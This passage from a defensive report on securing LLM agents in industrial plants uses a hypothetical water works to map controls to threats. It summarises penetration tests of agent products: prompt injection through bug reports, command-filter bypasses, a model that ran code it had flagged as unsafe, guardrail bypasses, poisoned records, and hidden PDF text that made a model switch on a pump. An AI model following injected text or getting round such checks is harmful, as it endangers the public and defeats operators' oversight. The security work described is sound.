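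Piccardo and colleagues also recommend a circuit breaker, which stops the exchange between agents when something unusual happens. The water works could set one to trip if the agents change more than five bookings in an hour. The last schedule a person approved would then stay in force until someone reviewed the changes. A burst main can also require many changes within an hour, so staff need to be able to reschedule crews by hand when the breaker trips.

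## Which controls answer which threats

Each of the five threats needs some controls of its own. A waterworks that keeps every false manual out of its document store can still lose control of its agent through a compromised tool update. The table groups the main controls by whether they prevent an attack, detect it, limit the damage or help staff recover.

| Threat | Prevent | Detect | Limit | Recover | Main remaining weakness |
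|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain compromise | Signed files, pinned versions, a fixed set of tools | Component inventory, staged updates with behavioural tests | Separate, narrow access for each component | Disconnect the component, restore an approved version | A backdoor passes every test that lacks its trigger |
| Retrieval poisoning | Few people with write access, review of changed values | Comparison with earlier editions, document provenance | Critical values from a controlled database | Delete the file, its passages and notes based on it; rebuild the index | A genuine supplier can send a false value |
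| Prompt injection | A plan fixed before the agent reads untrusted text | Monitoring of the whole series of tool calls | Read-only access, approval of the exact tool call | Stop the agent, remove the text, reverse its actions | Repeated attempts can succeed, using only permitted actions |
| Drift | Change control, a model file on the plant's own computers | Regular reference tests, CUSUM | Operating limits, a threshold for switching the agent off | Roll back the software or update it to match the plant | A slow change can shift the baseline too |
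| Coordination attack | Authenticated messages with fixed fields | Message logs, independent measurements | Narrow delegation, circuit breaker | Return to the last approved schedule, clean shared memory | A deceived agent sends valid requests |

Most controls in the "Prevent" column work against only one threat. For example, a signature on a tool update does nothing about a worn pump. Controls in the "Limit" column work against more threats because they restrict what the agent can do, whatever has misled it. This helps at a plant, where staff may notice a strange proposal long before they know its cause. A utility that can't afford everything in the table should start with controls that work against several threats.

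### Limiting what the agent can reach

Least privilege means giving the agent only the access its task requires. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), a guide written with four other US government bodies, notes that engineers can set read and write permissions for individual data points within a PLC. The agent's account could then read the chlorine concentration but not change the dosing setpoint, even though the same controller holds both.

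Permissions can also become outdated. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical customer-support agent whose software checks permissions only at start-up. After an attacker compromises one of its components, the agent keeps acting on the old approvals. The agencies recommend checking every request when the agent makes it and issuing credentials that expire when the job is complete.

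Read-only access is a strict form of least privilege that suits an agent that only advises. The agent's account or the network has to enforce it, not the prompt. A read-only agent can still leak what it reads or give harmful advice. Even reading can disrupt a plant. CISA's guide warns that active network scans may knock older devices offline. Querying a copy of the historian is therefore safer than querying the PLCs.

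Zones and conduits apply the same principle to the network. In the IEC 62443 standards, a zone is a group of assets with shared security requirements, and a conduit is the controlled path between zones. The water works could put its PLCs and SCADA software in one zone and the agent and its documents in another. The conduit could be a data diode, hardware that lets data travel in only one direction, so readings can leave the plant but commands can't come back.

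But a data diode also lets false sensor readings through to the agent, and an operator may then enter the agent's resulting dose by hand. CISA's zero-trust guide warns that "segmentation alone is not foolproof", because people can bridge isolated networks, misconfigure them or write access rules that are too broad.

### Checking what the agent proposes

Fixed limits outside the model are rules in conventional code or in a PLC that the agent can't change. *Self-Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM-Based Security Pattern Selection for IoT Systems* (Jamshidi, Khomh and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to network defence. Its LLM agents respond to an attack by proposing a combination from an approved catalogue of ten security measures, such as blocking a sender or separating part of the network. Conventional code then makes the final selection, rejecting anything outside the catalogue, measures that conflict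 with one another, and combinations that need too much computing power.

The tests used network gateways and recorded attack traffic, not a plant. In workloads of 500 and 1,000 decisions, the system never activated conflicting measures. The design largely guarantees this, provided nobody tampers with the catalogue or the code. The result doesn't show that the system chose the best measure each time, because an attacker who distorts the agents' picture of the traffic can still influence which approved measures they propose. Similarly, a dosing limit doesn't stop an attacker who distorts an agent's picture of the process from influencing which permitted dose it chooses.

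Simulation can catch some harmful proposals that a fixed limit would allow. Before an action reaches the real equipment, software applies it to a model of the plant and predicts the result. For a new chlorine dose, it could predict the concentration at the far end of the network and reject the proposal if too little would remain. The digital twin in Xia's design could host such a check. The prediction depends on the accuracy of the model and its inputs. If the agent and the simulator both use the same falsified flow reading, the simulator may confirm the agent's mistake. The simulator also becomes less accurate when the plant changes and nobody updates the model.

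A human approver can stop proposals that no rule anticipated. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want the system's designers or operators, never the agent, to decide which actions need approval. They recommend classifying actions by reversibility, impact and likelihood of harm. At the water works, staff can easily cancel a work order but can't recall chlorine that has reached people's homes, so a change to the chlorine setpoint needs approval more than a work order does.

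For systems that only advise, the joint principles that CISA and its partners published in December 2025 suggest using the plant's existing change procedure. Engineering, safety and operations staff usually review each change separately, which is reasonable for a new maintenance interval but too slow for today's chlorine dose. The operator has to judge the dose alone and may get worse at it with practice. If one proposal in 1,000 is harmful, an operator who accepts everything is right 99.9% of the time and gets almost no experience of refusing. Training sessions with deliberately bad proposals could help. Approval steps have also failed in penetration tests of agent products, so the software behind the "accept" button needs testing too.

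### Protection that doesn't depend on the agent

An independent safety system takes no input from the agent, so it works the same way whether a prompt injection, a worn pump or an operator's typing error causes a dangerous dose. CISA's zero-trust guide recommends separating safety systems from ordinary control systems on the network. This separation needs maintenance because attackers target safety systems too. The guide lists Trisis, for example, as OT malware designed to attack a safety system.

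Engineers also have to decide what counts as a safe state. A safety system that responds to an overdose by stopping the chlorine pump may leave the town with undisinfected water. It might need to stop the water flow as well, or start a standby pump. The same problem affects automatic responses to cyberattacks. MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Feds to Adapt Zero Trust to Protect Critical Infrastructure* quotes Walid Dimachkie of the security company Appgate, who warns against automating remediation because it could interrupt a clean water supply. A utility can safely let software disconnect an advisory agent, but shutting down the process should be left to an operator or to safety logic that engineers have designed for that process.

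Logging helps staff detect an attack and recover from it. The record of each proposal should include the passages the agent retrieved, its tool calls, the result of each check and who approved the proposal. CISA and its partners recommend logging the AI under a different identity from users and other machines. Otherwise an investigator can't tell whether an operator or the agent changed a work order. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add that agents should have no write access to logs, and that logs should be deleted only after a person has reviewed the request. They also admit that agents produce long, repetitive records in which the important events are hard to find.

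Manual fallback lets the plant operate without the agent, and some plants also prepare for losing their control system. The technology blog The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security*, cites a SANS Institute survey in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations for more than 48 hours. That figure is based on self-assessment, not drills. Losing an advisory agent should be much easier to manage than losing the control system, because the PLCs still run and operators can choose setpoints from written procedures. That advantage disappears if the utility later lets the agent run the process and the operators lose their skills.

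### A false manual, followed to the pump

The invented case of the false dosing limit shows how these layers work together. An intruder at the pump supplier has changed the limit in the manual to 3.5 mg/L. The limit is 2.0 mg/L in the works' own procedure and 4.0 mg/L in the PLC, and the usual dose is about 1.6 mg/L.

1. Document review: Software shows an engineer that the limit has changed since the last edition. The engineer can check it against the works' own design calculation and reject the manual. If the engineer approves it, the false limit enters the document store.
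2. The agent's access: The agent retrieves the manual and proposes 3.2 mg/L. It has no write access to the PLC, so the dose doesn't change yet.
3. Policy check: The 2.0 mg/L limit in the controlled database stops the proposal, even though the review failed and the agent used the false limit, unless someone has copied the manual's figure into the database.
4. Operator: The proposal is twice the usual dose, which an experienced operator should question. But the agent has cited a genuine page from the supplier's manual, and the screen shows that the policy check has passed. A busy operator may accept.
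5. PLC limit: The PLC accepts 3.2 mg/L because it is below 4.0 mg/L. It would stop a dose of 32 mg/L caused by a misplaced decimal point, even if every other check had failed.
6. Independent measurement: A chlorine analyser after the pump detects the high concentration and raises an alarm or triggers the safety system. Some overdosed water has already passed the pump, so this layer can only limit the harm.

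The number of layers says little about how well they protect the town. Ignoring the PLC, which accepts this dose anyway, the probability that the false limit gets through review, policy check and operator is

P(review fails) × P(check fails, given that review failed) × P(operator accepts, given that both failed)

If the layers fail independently with probabilities of 30%, 5% and 40%, the attack reaches the pump 0.6% of the time. But if engineers who approve a manual often copy its limit into the database, and operators rarely question a proposal that has passed the policy check, the second probability might rise to 50% and the third to 80%. The attack would then reach the pump 12% of the time (0.3 × 0.5 × 0.8), twenty times as often. To make the layers more independent, the utility can base the database limit on a source other than the manual and show the operator a recent laboratory result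 next to the proposal.

### Harmful doses within the limits

A more difficult case is a dose that is normal on most days and wrong today. Impurities in the water use up some of the chlorine, an amount that engineers call the chlorine demand. Roughly,

remaining chlorine = dose − demand

On an ordinary day, the demand is 1.1 mg/L, so the usual dose of 1.6 mg/L leaves 0.5 mg/L to protect the water on its way to the taps. After a storm, more organic matter in the river raises the demand to 1.5 mg/L, and the same dose leaves only 0.1 mg/L.

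Suppose the false manual also claims that the pump compensates for storms automatically. When the operator asks what dose to use, the agent recommends staying at 1.6 mg/L. For the table, we assume that the utility has added a 1.0 mg/L minimum to its policy check.

| Proposed dose | Policy check, 1.0 to 2.0 mg/L | Operator | PLC limit, 4.0 mg/L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 mg/L | Rejects | Should notice at once | Rejects |
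| 3.2 mg/L | Rejects | May notice, since it is twice the usual dose | Accepts |
| 1.6 mg/L after a storm | Accepts | Sees the usual number | Accepts |

Narrowing the fixed band won't help, because 1.6 mg/L has to remain available for ordinary days. Limiting how quickly the dose can change won't help either, because this attack leaves the dose unchanged. Such a limit would slow an attacker who wanted a sudden cut, but here it could delay the increase the water needs.

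The utility could instead make the lower limit depend on current conditions. If at least 0.4 mg/L must remain, the minimum dose is the measured demand plus 0.4 mg/L. After the storm, the minimum is 1.9 mg/L, so the policy check rejects a dose of 1.6 mg/L. CISA's zero-trust guide describes a related form of monitoring where engineers define the system's range of valid behaviour, much as they do for simple safety systems.

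This rule needs a measurement of demand that doesn't come from the agent or its documents, such as a regular laboratory test. An attacker who can also falsify that measurement can bypass the rule. The rule can also block a correct dose when an instrument fails, so operators need an emergency override, and the agent must never have its password. CISA's guide calls for emergency access to OT, with documented procedures and strict auditing.

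Even with the better limit, a slightly high dose every day could increase harmful by-products without triggering an alarm. As with slow drift, staff would have to compare doses and laboratory results over several months to notice it.

### Whether following IEC 62443 leaves little risk

Scott Reynolds, a past president of the International Society of Automation (ISA), doesn't think AI calls for a very different approach. In Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment*, he argues that plants following the IEC 62443 standards should have "little risk from embedded AI", meaning AI built into industrial control software.

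1. The standards divide a plant into zones and allow only the communication that the owner has explicitly permitted.
2. An AI component has to obey these network rules like any other software.
3. If it tries to contact an outside service without permission, the network blocks the connection by default.
4. Embedded AI therefore adds little risk to a plant that follows the standards.

Blocking unlisted connections stops an AI feature from quietly sending plant data to its vendor, and stops outsiders from connecting to it directly. The same article cites a 2025 IBM study in which 13% of organisations reported breaches of AI models or applications, and 97% of those organisations lacked proper access controls for AI. These breaches affected business systems, and the 97% figure can't show that poor access controls caused them without a comparison with organisations that had no breach. Still, it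 fits Reynolds' view that many owners haven't done the basics.

The false manual is a problem for the fourth step because it needs no forbidden connection. The utility allows the download from the supplier, the agent's access to the document store, the display of proposals to the operator and the operator's changes to the setpoint. A firewall that checks who communicates with whom would not block any of these. A file with a limit of 3.5 mg/L travels over the same conduit as one with a limit of 2.0 mg/L. EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft's office assistant, similarly sent stolen data through a Microsoft service that the security rules allowed.

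Reynolds' defenders could reply that this interprets his advice too narrowly. According to Nozomi Networks' *Zero Trust in OT*, the ISA published a paper in 2024 on how the standards can achieve the aims of zero trust, an approach that assumes an intruder may already be inside and keeps verifying access. A plant that applies the standards this way lists permitted connections and can also check what passes through a conduit. At the water works, the conduit to the PLC could accept only a number for the dose, within a range that depends on the measured chlorine demand. In the same Food Engineering article, Lauren Blocker of Rockwell Automation recommends that plants look for unexpected changes to process variables, even when an authenticated account made them.

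I think the best version of the reply is that the standards can limit the harm a false manual causes, even though they can't make the manual true. If the agent's zone has no direct connection to the control zone, and the conduit accepts only a few well-checked values, a successful attack produces a bad number within a narrow range. Reynolds' conclusion is fairly convincing for AI that reads only plant sensors. For an agent that reads manuals and work orders, whether it holds depends on how much harm the worst permitted value can do. An assessor should determine this for every conduit before calling the remaining risk small.

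### What the official guidance recommends

Three government documents cover most of these controls, with different emphases. The December 2025 joint principles, which concern AI in OT, recommend one-way data transfer, human involvement in active control, and thresholds for returning to conventional automation. They also advise owners to demand that vendors give them details about the AI in their products and the right to switch AI features off. Plants should add the AI's possible failures to their existing safety and incident procedures.

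The 2026 guidance on agentic AI from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners is about IT. It recommends using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and increasing their autonomy in stages. It also recommends controls including an approved list of tools, human approval for high-impact actions, and the ability to return to an earlier version.

CISA's zero-trust guide from April 2026 covers OT with or without AI. Its main recommendations are to know every asset on the network, restrict access to each one, and design zones that keep working when outside connections fail. It also recommends backing up the system before and after every configuration change, and testing the incident plan at least once a year. In October 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) issued its own zero-trust guidance for OT. ExecutiveGov reports that this guidance warns of new attack surfaces as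 organisations add AI to their plants. MeriTalk's *NSA Issues Zero Trust Guidance for Defense Operational Technology* notes the NSA's concern that older equipment may not support the necessary controls.

None of the three main documents presents tests of how well its measures protect an industrial agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners write that gaps in current evaluation methods can make it "nearly impossible" to validate agent security reliably. Researchers have tested some of the same measures elsewhere, with mixed results.

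| Recommendation | Where it appears | Relevant evidence | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate the agent | All three | A sandbox stopped the AgentWorm attack completely | General-purpose agents on an isolated network |
| Enforce hard constraints in code | Agentic guidance | No conflicting measures activated in the tests by Jamshidi and colleagues | Network gateways with recorded traffic |
| Filter inputs for injections | Agentic guidance | Adaptive attacks got past four filters at least 71% of the time | Simulated office tasks |
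| Give the agent explicit prohibitions | Agentic guidance | A written rule reduced harmful actions from 47% to 26% | Coding agents with tampered skills |
| Have agents check one another | Agentic guidance | Attacks with two compromised agents succeeded 51% to 62% of the time | Simulated companies |
| Send data out of the plant one way | Joint principles, zero-trust guide | An argument from the design; no test presented | None |
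| Require human approval | Joint principles, agentic guidance | No test presented | None |
| Prepare to operate manually | Joint principles | A survey of organisations' own estimates | Industrial organisations |

The evidence is strongest for controls that restrict the agent from outside, and weaker for those that rely on a model to detect an attack. The agentic guidance suggests giving agents retrieved documents to reduce invented answers, but this can create a new route for attackers, because a poisoned manual can reach the model through retrieval.

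A control can be useful even if it hasn't been tested. A data diode blocks return traffic by design, and a utility can verify that on its own equipment. But the value of human approval depends on how tired, experienced and well informed the operator is. The joint principles recommend testing AI first on dedicated test equipment, then on more realistic systems that include real hardware, and only then in production. The water works could file the false manual in a copy of its document store and connect the agent to a spare PLC with no pump attached. Engineers would then see whether the policy check stops 3.2 mg/L, and how many operators accept 1.6 mg/L after a simulated storm.

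## What penetration tests of agent products have found

Engineers can file a false manual in a copy of the document store to test the water works against an attack they already know about. A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses, including ones nobody has thought of. The published tests of AI agents cover software and office products, so engineers need to adapt the results somewhat before applying them to a plant.

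### How a penetration test differs from other tests

A conventional software test checks whether a program gives the specified output for a given input. A benchmark sets many agents the same tasks, usually in a simulation, so that researchers can compare scores. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) describes a benchmark with over 50 simulated environments, where the designers can reverse every action an agent takes. A penetration test examines one product as its owner has set it up. It can reveal a password that somebody left on a server, which no benchmark would contain, but it doesn't show how agents compare in general.

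The tester and the owner first agree on the scope, which covers the systems the tester may attack and the attackers to imitate. For ordinary software, the scope is largely a list of machines and accounts, but for an agent it must also include the documents and messages the agent reads. The tester and the owner then agree on the tester's access. A black-box tester sees only what an outsider would, while a white-box tester also gets the code and network diagrams. White-box access saves time, but some findings may depend on knowledge that a real attacker would lack.

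An exploit for ordinary software usually works every time, so one demonstration is enough. An attack on an agent may work on the fifth attempt and fail on the next ten, because LLM output is partly random. If an attack works with probability p in each independent run, the number of runs that gives the tester a 95% chance of seeing it at least once is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

A tester needs 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success from an attack that works 10% of the time, and 299 runs for an attack that works 1% of the time. The same numbers apply when retesting after a repair, so a single run in which the attack fails is very little evidence that the repair worked.

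Finally, the tester has to prove that the attack had an effect. An agent's statement that it has changed a setpoint is poor evidence, since LLMs sometimes claim to have done things they haven't. In a plant, even a record of the change may not be enough. *PLCBench* (2026), which studies AI agents as attackers, points out that a PLC can accept a valid command that is irrelevant to the process, is then overwritten by the control logic, or is too weak to have a lasting effect.

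### A code-repair assistant

In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) describe two tests that their team at IBM Research ran in 2025 on proprietary agent products. The first product repairs bugs on GitHub, a website where developers store code and discuss bug reports. When a project's owner tags a bug report, the product copies the project's code, and one or more agents look for the fault. A judging step then picks the best diagnosis. If the owner has asked for a repair, other agents write candidate repairs, and an LLM chooses one for the owner to review.

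The testers assumed two kinds of attacker, a contributor and a malicious owner. The contributor can read a project's code and file bug reports but can't change anything, and has to wait for an innocent owner to tag the report. The malicious owner can also change the code of their own project. Either might want to damage or read other people's projects, or take over the cloud computers that run the assistant.

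Eykholt and colleagues received the assistant's code, a diagram of its infrastructure and a copy of the product in an isolated pre-production environment, so they couldn't disrupt the live service. They say a determined outsider could have worked out similar information by watching how the assistant responded.

When a bug report contradicted the code, the assistant often relied on the report. A contributor could therefore use a false error message to lead it to alter its working copy of the code to match, and then to propose a repair for an invented fault. The assistant also posted detailed feedback when an injection failed. Since anyone could install it on their own project, attackers could practise there first.

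A contributor could also get the assistant to run arbitrary commands on the computer that hosted it, and the testers used this to open a connection to a server outside the company. The assistant ran in a container meant to isolate it from other software, but the container still had access to cloud storage with copies of other projects' code. Someone who was only allowed to file a bug report could therefore have reached private code from projects they had no connection with.

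### A platform for building agents

The second product lets customers build chatbots from a library of tools and publish them. The testers assumed the attacker was an ordinary customer, and wanted to know whether that customer could get from the chatbot's environment into the provider's. Building a malicious chatbot was out of scope, because any customer can do that without breaking into anything.

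Two tools made this possible because both ran code on the provider's computers. One was a Python interpreter that the model operated. When the testers requested code that would open a connection to an outside server, the model identified the code as potentially unsafe, then wrote and ran it anyway. The other was a tool builder with a debugging screen, which ran the customer's code without involving the model, so safety training could not have helped.

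Inside the container, the testers found security certificates and the addresses of internal services. Nothing restricted outgoing connections. Files from earlier sessions remained in storage, so one customer might have been able to read another's data. The developers had added few restrictions because they considered the platform a playground and expected customers to add safeguards before putting a chatbot into production.

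Eykholt and colleagues give no success rates for either test, so their results show what an attacker could do but not how many attempts it would take.

### Why approval, command filters and monitoring failed

After the tests, the researchers asked the developers which protections they had relied on. The repair assistant's team answered that an owner who tags a report is "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". But GitHub formats bug reports for display, and an attacker can use the formatting to hide an instruction from the owner while leaving it in the raw text that the agent receives.

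The approval also came too early, before the agent had decided what to do. The owner could still reject the finished repair, but by then the agent might already have run the attacker's commands. Eykholt and colleagues conclude that user approval isn't a reliable security boundary. That is true of approving a whole task in advance, but the tests are weaker evidence about approving one exact action, such as a dose of 1.6 mg/L, that can't take effect until the operator has seen it.

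The assistant's command filter had a list of permitted commands and a list of banned ones. Some permitted commands had little-known options that could start other programs. The software also skipped the check for banned commands once a command matched the permitted list, so an attacker could attach a banned command to a permitted one. The developers could have corrected that mistake, but a command line offers so many ways to do the same thing that another gap would probably have remained. A plant can avoid most of this problem by giving its agent narrow tools, because a tool that accepts only a pump number and a date is much easier to check than one that accepts commands.

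The team had also relied on its existing cloud monitoring, which looked for suspicious activity from outside addresses. The agent's commands came from a trusted internal service, so they raised no alarm. The researchers compare such an agent to an insider whom an outsider can control. A plant's monitoring could miss similar attacks if it treats everything the agent's account does as normal.

Their recommendations fall into four groups:

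- Sandboxing: run the agent's code with minimal rights in an isolated environment, and allow outgoing connections only to listed addresses.
- Fine-grained access control: decide each tool call by the user, the data and the current task, not by a fixed role.
- Checks on inputs and outputs: look for hidden instructions in what the agent reads, and check its tool calls and answers before they take effect.
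- Logging and monitoring: record the agent's written reasoning, actions and results, which the products did not always do.

The paper reports no retest with these measures in place. Restricting outgoing connections would at least have blocked the outside connection the testers opened in the first test.

In February 2026 the team also reviewed the code and design of OpenClaw, the general-purpose assistant later used in the AgentWorm experiments. They did not run a penetration test, so some of the risks are theoretical. OpenClaw had more protection than the two products from 2025, including lists of permitted users and tools, and containers for running tools. However, its rules apply at several levels with complicated precedence, and an owner can write a rule that passes an automated audit but doesn't do what the owner intended.

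OpenClaw's main session ran outside the sandbox by default, with all the user's permissions. The reviewers warned that an injected instruction could in theory change OpenClaw's settings and switch off its protections. AgentWorm has since demonstrated part of this by getting agents to alter their own configuration files.

### Agents that carry out penetration tests

Security teams increasingly use AI agents to do penetration tests, and these agents can be attacked too. In *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team*, Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues (2026) examined 12 open-source penetration-testing agents. They assumed that the attacker controls the computer the agent is testing and knows nothing about the agent. Most of the researchers work for Cracken, a security company with a commercial interest in the subject.

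1. The attacker sets up that computer to look like a developer's web server with a folder exposed by mistake. The folder holds an encrypted password file and the only program that can open it.
2. The agent downloads the program and inspects it. The program works as described and contains no malicious code, only a deliberate programming error of a kind that honest developers also make.
3. The agent runs the program on the password file, which exploits the error and gives the attacker control of the environment in which the agent runs its tools.

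No step of the attack involves a hidden instruction, so a filter for prompt injections has nothing to detect. The researchers tried three such decoys on 10 of the agents with six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, running each combination once. The attack succeeded in 176 of 180 runs (97.8%), which they confirmed by checking for a marker file that only the attacker's code would create. In the other four runs, the model refused to start a penetration test.

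Pasquini and colleagues rebuilt the agents' prompts and tools in a common framework to automate the runs, so these figures are for reconstructions of the agents. The agents are also unusually easy to deceive in this way because a penetration tester is supposed to download suspicious files and try them out.

The researchers then examined how far the attacker could get from this first foothold.

| What the attacker could do | Agents affected |
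|---|---|
| Steal secrets, such as access keys for AI services | 11 of 12 |
| Keep control after a restart by altering the agent's program or settings | 10 of 12 |
| Get past the isolation around the agent to the operator's own computer, at least in part | 10 of 12 |
| Run any code on that computer | 8 of 12 |

Seven of the agents had guardrails, such as a list of about 150 sensitive websites that one agent must not access, but testers bypassed every guardrail. The guardrails checked the commands that the model proposed, not what the machine running those commands did. An attacker who controlled that machine could send traffic anywhere without the model proposing anything. Even without that control, putting a forbidden command in a file and running the file bypassed the check.

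Pasquini and colleagues therefore recommend assuming that the model and the machine it works on will be compromised. That machine should hold no secrets and have no route to the software that directs it. This is sound advice for a plant as well. If a utility hires testers who use such an agent, for example, an intruder already in the network could take over the agent and gain whatever access the testers have.

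### A travel assistant and its firewall

Milliman's *Securing AI agents* (2026) reports a test of a fictional assistant that the consulting firm built for booking holidays in Cornwall. DeepKeep, an Israeli security company, attacked it through its public interface without access to the code. An automated agent ran large numbers of attacks, while researchers handled the trickier conversations themselves.

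DeepKeep reported nine weaknesses in the assistant. The assistant disclosed a supposed third party's booking details, inserted false records and added a column to the hotel database. One question about every hotel in Cornwall caused so many tool calls that an outside service stopped responding to the assistant. The report also lists a financial loss because the assistant confirmed a free night after receiving a false system message and a story of personal hardship. The report doesn't say whether the booking record changed, so it doesn't prove that this attack had an effect, which a penetration test should do.

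The example closest to the pump manual is a poisoned hotel record. The owner of the cheapest hotel in Newquay adds a fake official notice to its entry, stating that the town's other hotels have lost their licences. When a guest later asks which hotels are available, the assistant recommends only the owner's hotel. The owner was allowed to edit the entry, and the guest's question was harmless.

DeepKeep also sells a firewall for AI agents. In Milliman's test it blocked 94% of attacks and wrongly blocked 4% of legitimate requests. The paper doesn't give the number of attacks or explain how they were chosen, and DeepKeep, which found the problems, had an interest in showing that its product solves them. Even if the 94% figure is accurate, an attacker who made 20 independent attacks would have a 71% chance of getting at least one past the firewall. The test also applied the firewall only to users'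 messages, where it couldn't have detected the false notice in the hotel record.

Milliman had protected the assistant only with written instructions and a filter on the topic of requests, so the nine findings are weak evidence about better-defended products. Unit 42, the research group of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, also attacked its own application, an investment assistant with three agents. It built the assistant in two agent frameworks and ran the same nine attacks on both versions. Most of the weaknesses came from the design, settings and tools, not from either framework. In one attack, a user gave the assistant an internal address disguised as a news site, and its web reader fetched the page from the private network.

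### What carries over to plants

As of October 2026, there appears to be no published penetration test of an LLM agent deployed in a plant, and no public report of an attack on one. This is only weak evidence that such agents are safe, because few of them have much control over equipment yet and plant owners have good reason to keep test results private.

In the reported incidents, attackers used AI as a tool. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos* describes an intrusion at a water utility near Monterrey, Mexico, between December 2025 and February 2026. The attackers used Claude to plan the intrusion and write malicious tools, and GPT models to analyse the data they collected. They compromised the office network but failed to breach the control system. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz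 Allen set* (2026) reports that attackers have disrupted water utilities in at least seven US states within six months, though nobody has publicly attributed those attacks to AI.

The same article reports a laboratory test by the consulting firm Booz Allen, in which AI models attacked a replica of a factory's control network and achieved all eight of the firm's objectives. One SCADA gateway had open, authenticated connections to 14 devices, so breaking into it gave access to all of them. A tool server that connects a plant's agent to many controllers could be just as valuable to an intruder, who wouldn't need to deceive the agent.

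The closest published demonstrations of an attack on a plant's own agent come from a blogger who used mock SCADA software. In *From Prompt to Plant Shutdown* (veganmosfet, 2025), text hidden in a PDF made Claude Sonnet 4 switch on a simulated pump while summarising the document. The scenario assumes that an engineer had clicked "always accept" out of fatigue, so no approval request appeared. In *Models, Agents and Prompt Injections* (veganmosfet, 2025), all six models tested did the same after reading a web page, in an agent with no approval step. Larger models took more effort to manipulate. The blogger rewrote the attacks until they worked and gives no success rates, so these experiments show only that the attack is possible.

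Several findings from the software products should apply to plants with little change. The repair assistant accepted a false bug report that contradicted the code it could see, and a maintenance agent could also accept a work order that contradicts its sensor readings. Hidden text, early approval, leftover credentials and monitoring that treats internal accounts as safe could all occur at the water works.

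The command-filter failures matter only if an agent can run commands or code. The water works' agent can't, but an engineering agent that writes and tests PLC programs might need to. The 97.8% success rate doesn't apply to plants, because it comes from agents whose task is to try out a stranger's files. Plants also have fewer potential attackers of this kind, since a work-order system isn't open to the whole internet.

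Industrial plants differ most from the software tests in what happens after a successful attack. In the tests, control of a computer was usually the final goal. In a plant, the attacker still has to change the process, and the PLC's limits or the safety system may prevent that. If they don't, the harm is much harder to reverse than a bad code repair. Since penetration testers look for break-ins, they could easily miss a dose that is within the limits but wrong for the day's water.

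### Testing a plant's agent without endangering equipment

NIST advises care with penetration tests in OT because the equipment is sensitive to timing and has little spare computing capacity. It suggests testing a replicated, virtualised or simulated system. If the test must use the real system, the owner may have to take it offline, preferably during a planned outage. Tests on the office network also need precautions to keep them from spreading to the plant. These precautions matter for an agent that works on the office network but is connected to plant data.

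The assessors should understand the site's health, safety and environmental risks. NIST recommends independent testers but doesn't require them, even for high-impact systems, because few people have the necessary skills. A utility could pair an AI security tester with one of its process engineers.

Testers can start with mock equipment, which makes hundreds of runs practical. In *IndustriConnect*, Xavier, Jolly and colleagues (2026) tested MCP connections for three industrial protocols this way before connecting them to any plant. They completed 870 runs, including 210 with deliberate faults and 60 that tested recovery. These runs tested reliability, not security, but testers could use the same setup to repeat an injection 299 times.

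The next stage is a replica of the agent, with the same model version, prompts, tools and access rules, connected to a spare PLC. The replica's passwords must not work on the real plant. Testers can then repeat the attacks that succeeded on mock equipment, this time against real control hardware with no pump attached. Booz Allen's rules required human approval before any physical action, and a plant's test should require it too. A process engineer should also have the authority to stop the test at any time.

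For each category of threat, the water works' test could include the following.

| Category | What the testers do | Evidence that the attack worked |
|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain compromise | Change an approved tool's description; install an update that contains a harmless test backdoor | The agent loads the changed component and no check stops it |
| Retrieval poisoning | File a manual with a false dosing limit; request the network diagram from a contractor's account | A false dose passes the policy check; the contractor receives confidential text |
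| Prompt injection | Hide instructions for a harmless, recognisable action in work orders, e-mails and log entries | The requested tool call appears in the log, and the test system shows its effect |
| Drift | Change the model version; weaken the simulated chlorine solution; slowly falsify a sensor | Wrong proposals continue beyond an agreed time without an alarm |
| Coordination attack | Send false reports from a genuine agent's account; plant a false note in shared memory | The scheduling agent postpones an inspection in the test schedule |

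The drift tests can use the same replica, although only the falsified sensor is an attempt to break in. Testers should also try the agent's credentials from another computer, and check whether an operator can switch off approval requests by clicking "always accept". Operators should take part without knowing which proposals are false, because the utility also needs to test their decisions.

Testers should measure physical effects with an instrument that the attack can't reach. In Booz Allen's laboratory, a model found that it could send commands to controllers while making the operators' screens show false information. A flow meter on the test rig, read by hand, would still show the true output.

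On the live plant, engineers can compare the agent's settings, account rights and network rules with the replica's without attacking anything. If they need to confirm that the agent can't write to the real PLC, they should wait for an outage and physically isolate the chlorine pump before testing. Afterwards, they have to remove every planted document and any notes the agent saved about them, because anything left behind could cause a false dose months later.

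The utility should repeat the relevant tests after each change to the agent, and whenever a vendor reports a problem. CISA and its partners advise owners to have AI vendors disclose any sign that a product can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. Some repairs will have to wait for the next outage, and NIST allows for short-term measures until then. The simplest short-term measure for the water works' agent is to disconnect the affected tool.

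## Attack tests on simulated plants and control rooms

Researchers can let an attack on a simulated plant run until something breaks. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) did this in *NRT-Bench*, which simulates the control room of a nuclear power plant with language models as the operators. The researchers work at AIM Intelligence, a South Korean company, and at KAERI, the country's nuclear research institute. The plant is a text simulation with 14 variables, such as coolant pressure and reactor power. The simulation has little to do with reactor physics, but *NRT-Bench* is the most detailed published test of how a team of industrial agents behaves under sustained attack.

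### A control room run by five language-model roles

A senior reactor operator has final command. A reactor operator and a turbine operator each run one side of the plant, a field operator does minor jobs, and a safety advisor reviews decisions. In each run, the same model plays all five roles.

Conventional code classifies every proposed action by its type, the equipment it affects and the state of the plant, so a model can't get a major action through by calling it routine. The code blocks some actions outright, such as bypassing a safety system. Other high-impact actions need approval from a simulated human, which is a set of fixed rules.

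The attacker can't touch the controls and can only send messages through four channels:

- An outsider sends regulatory notices, public inquiries or work requests.
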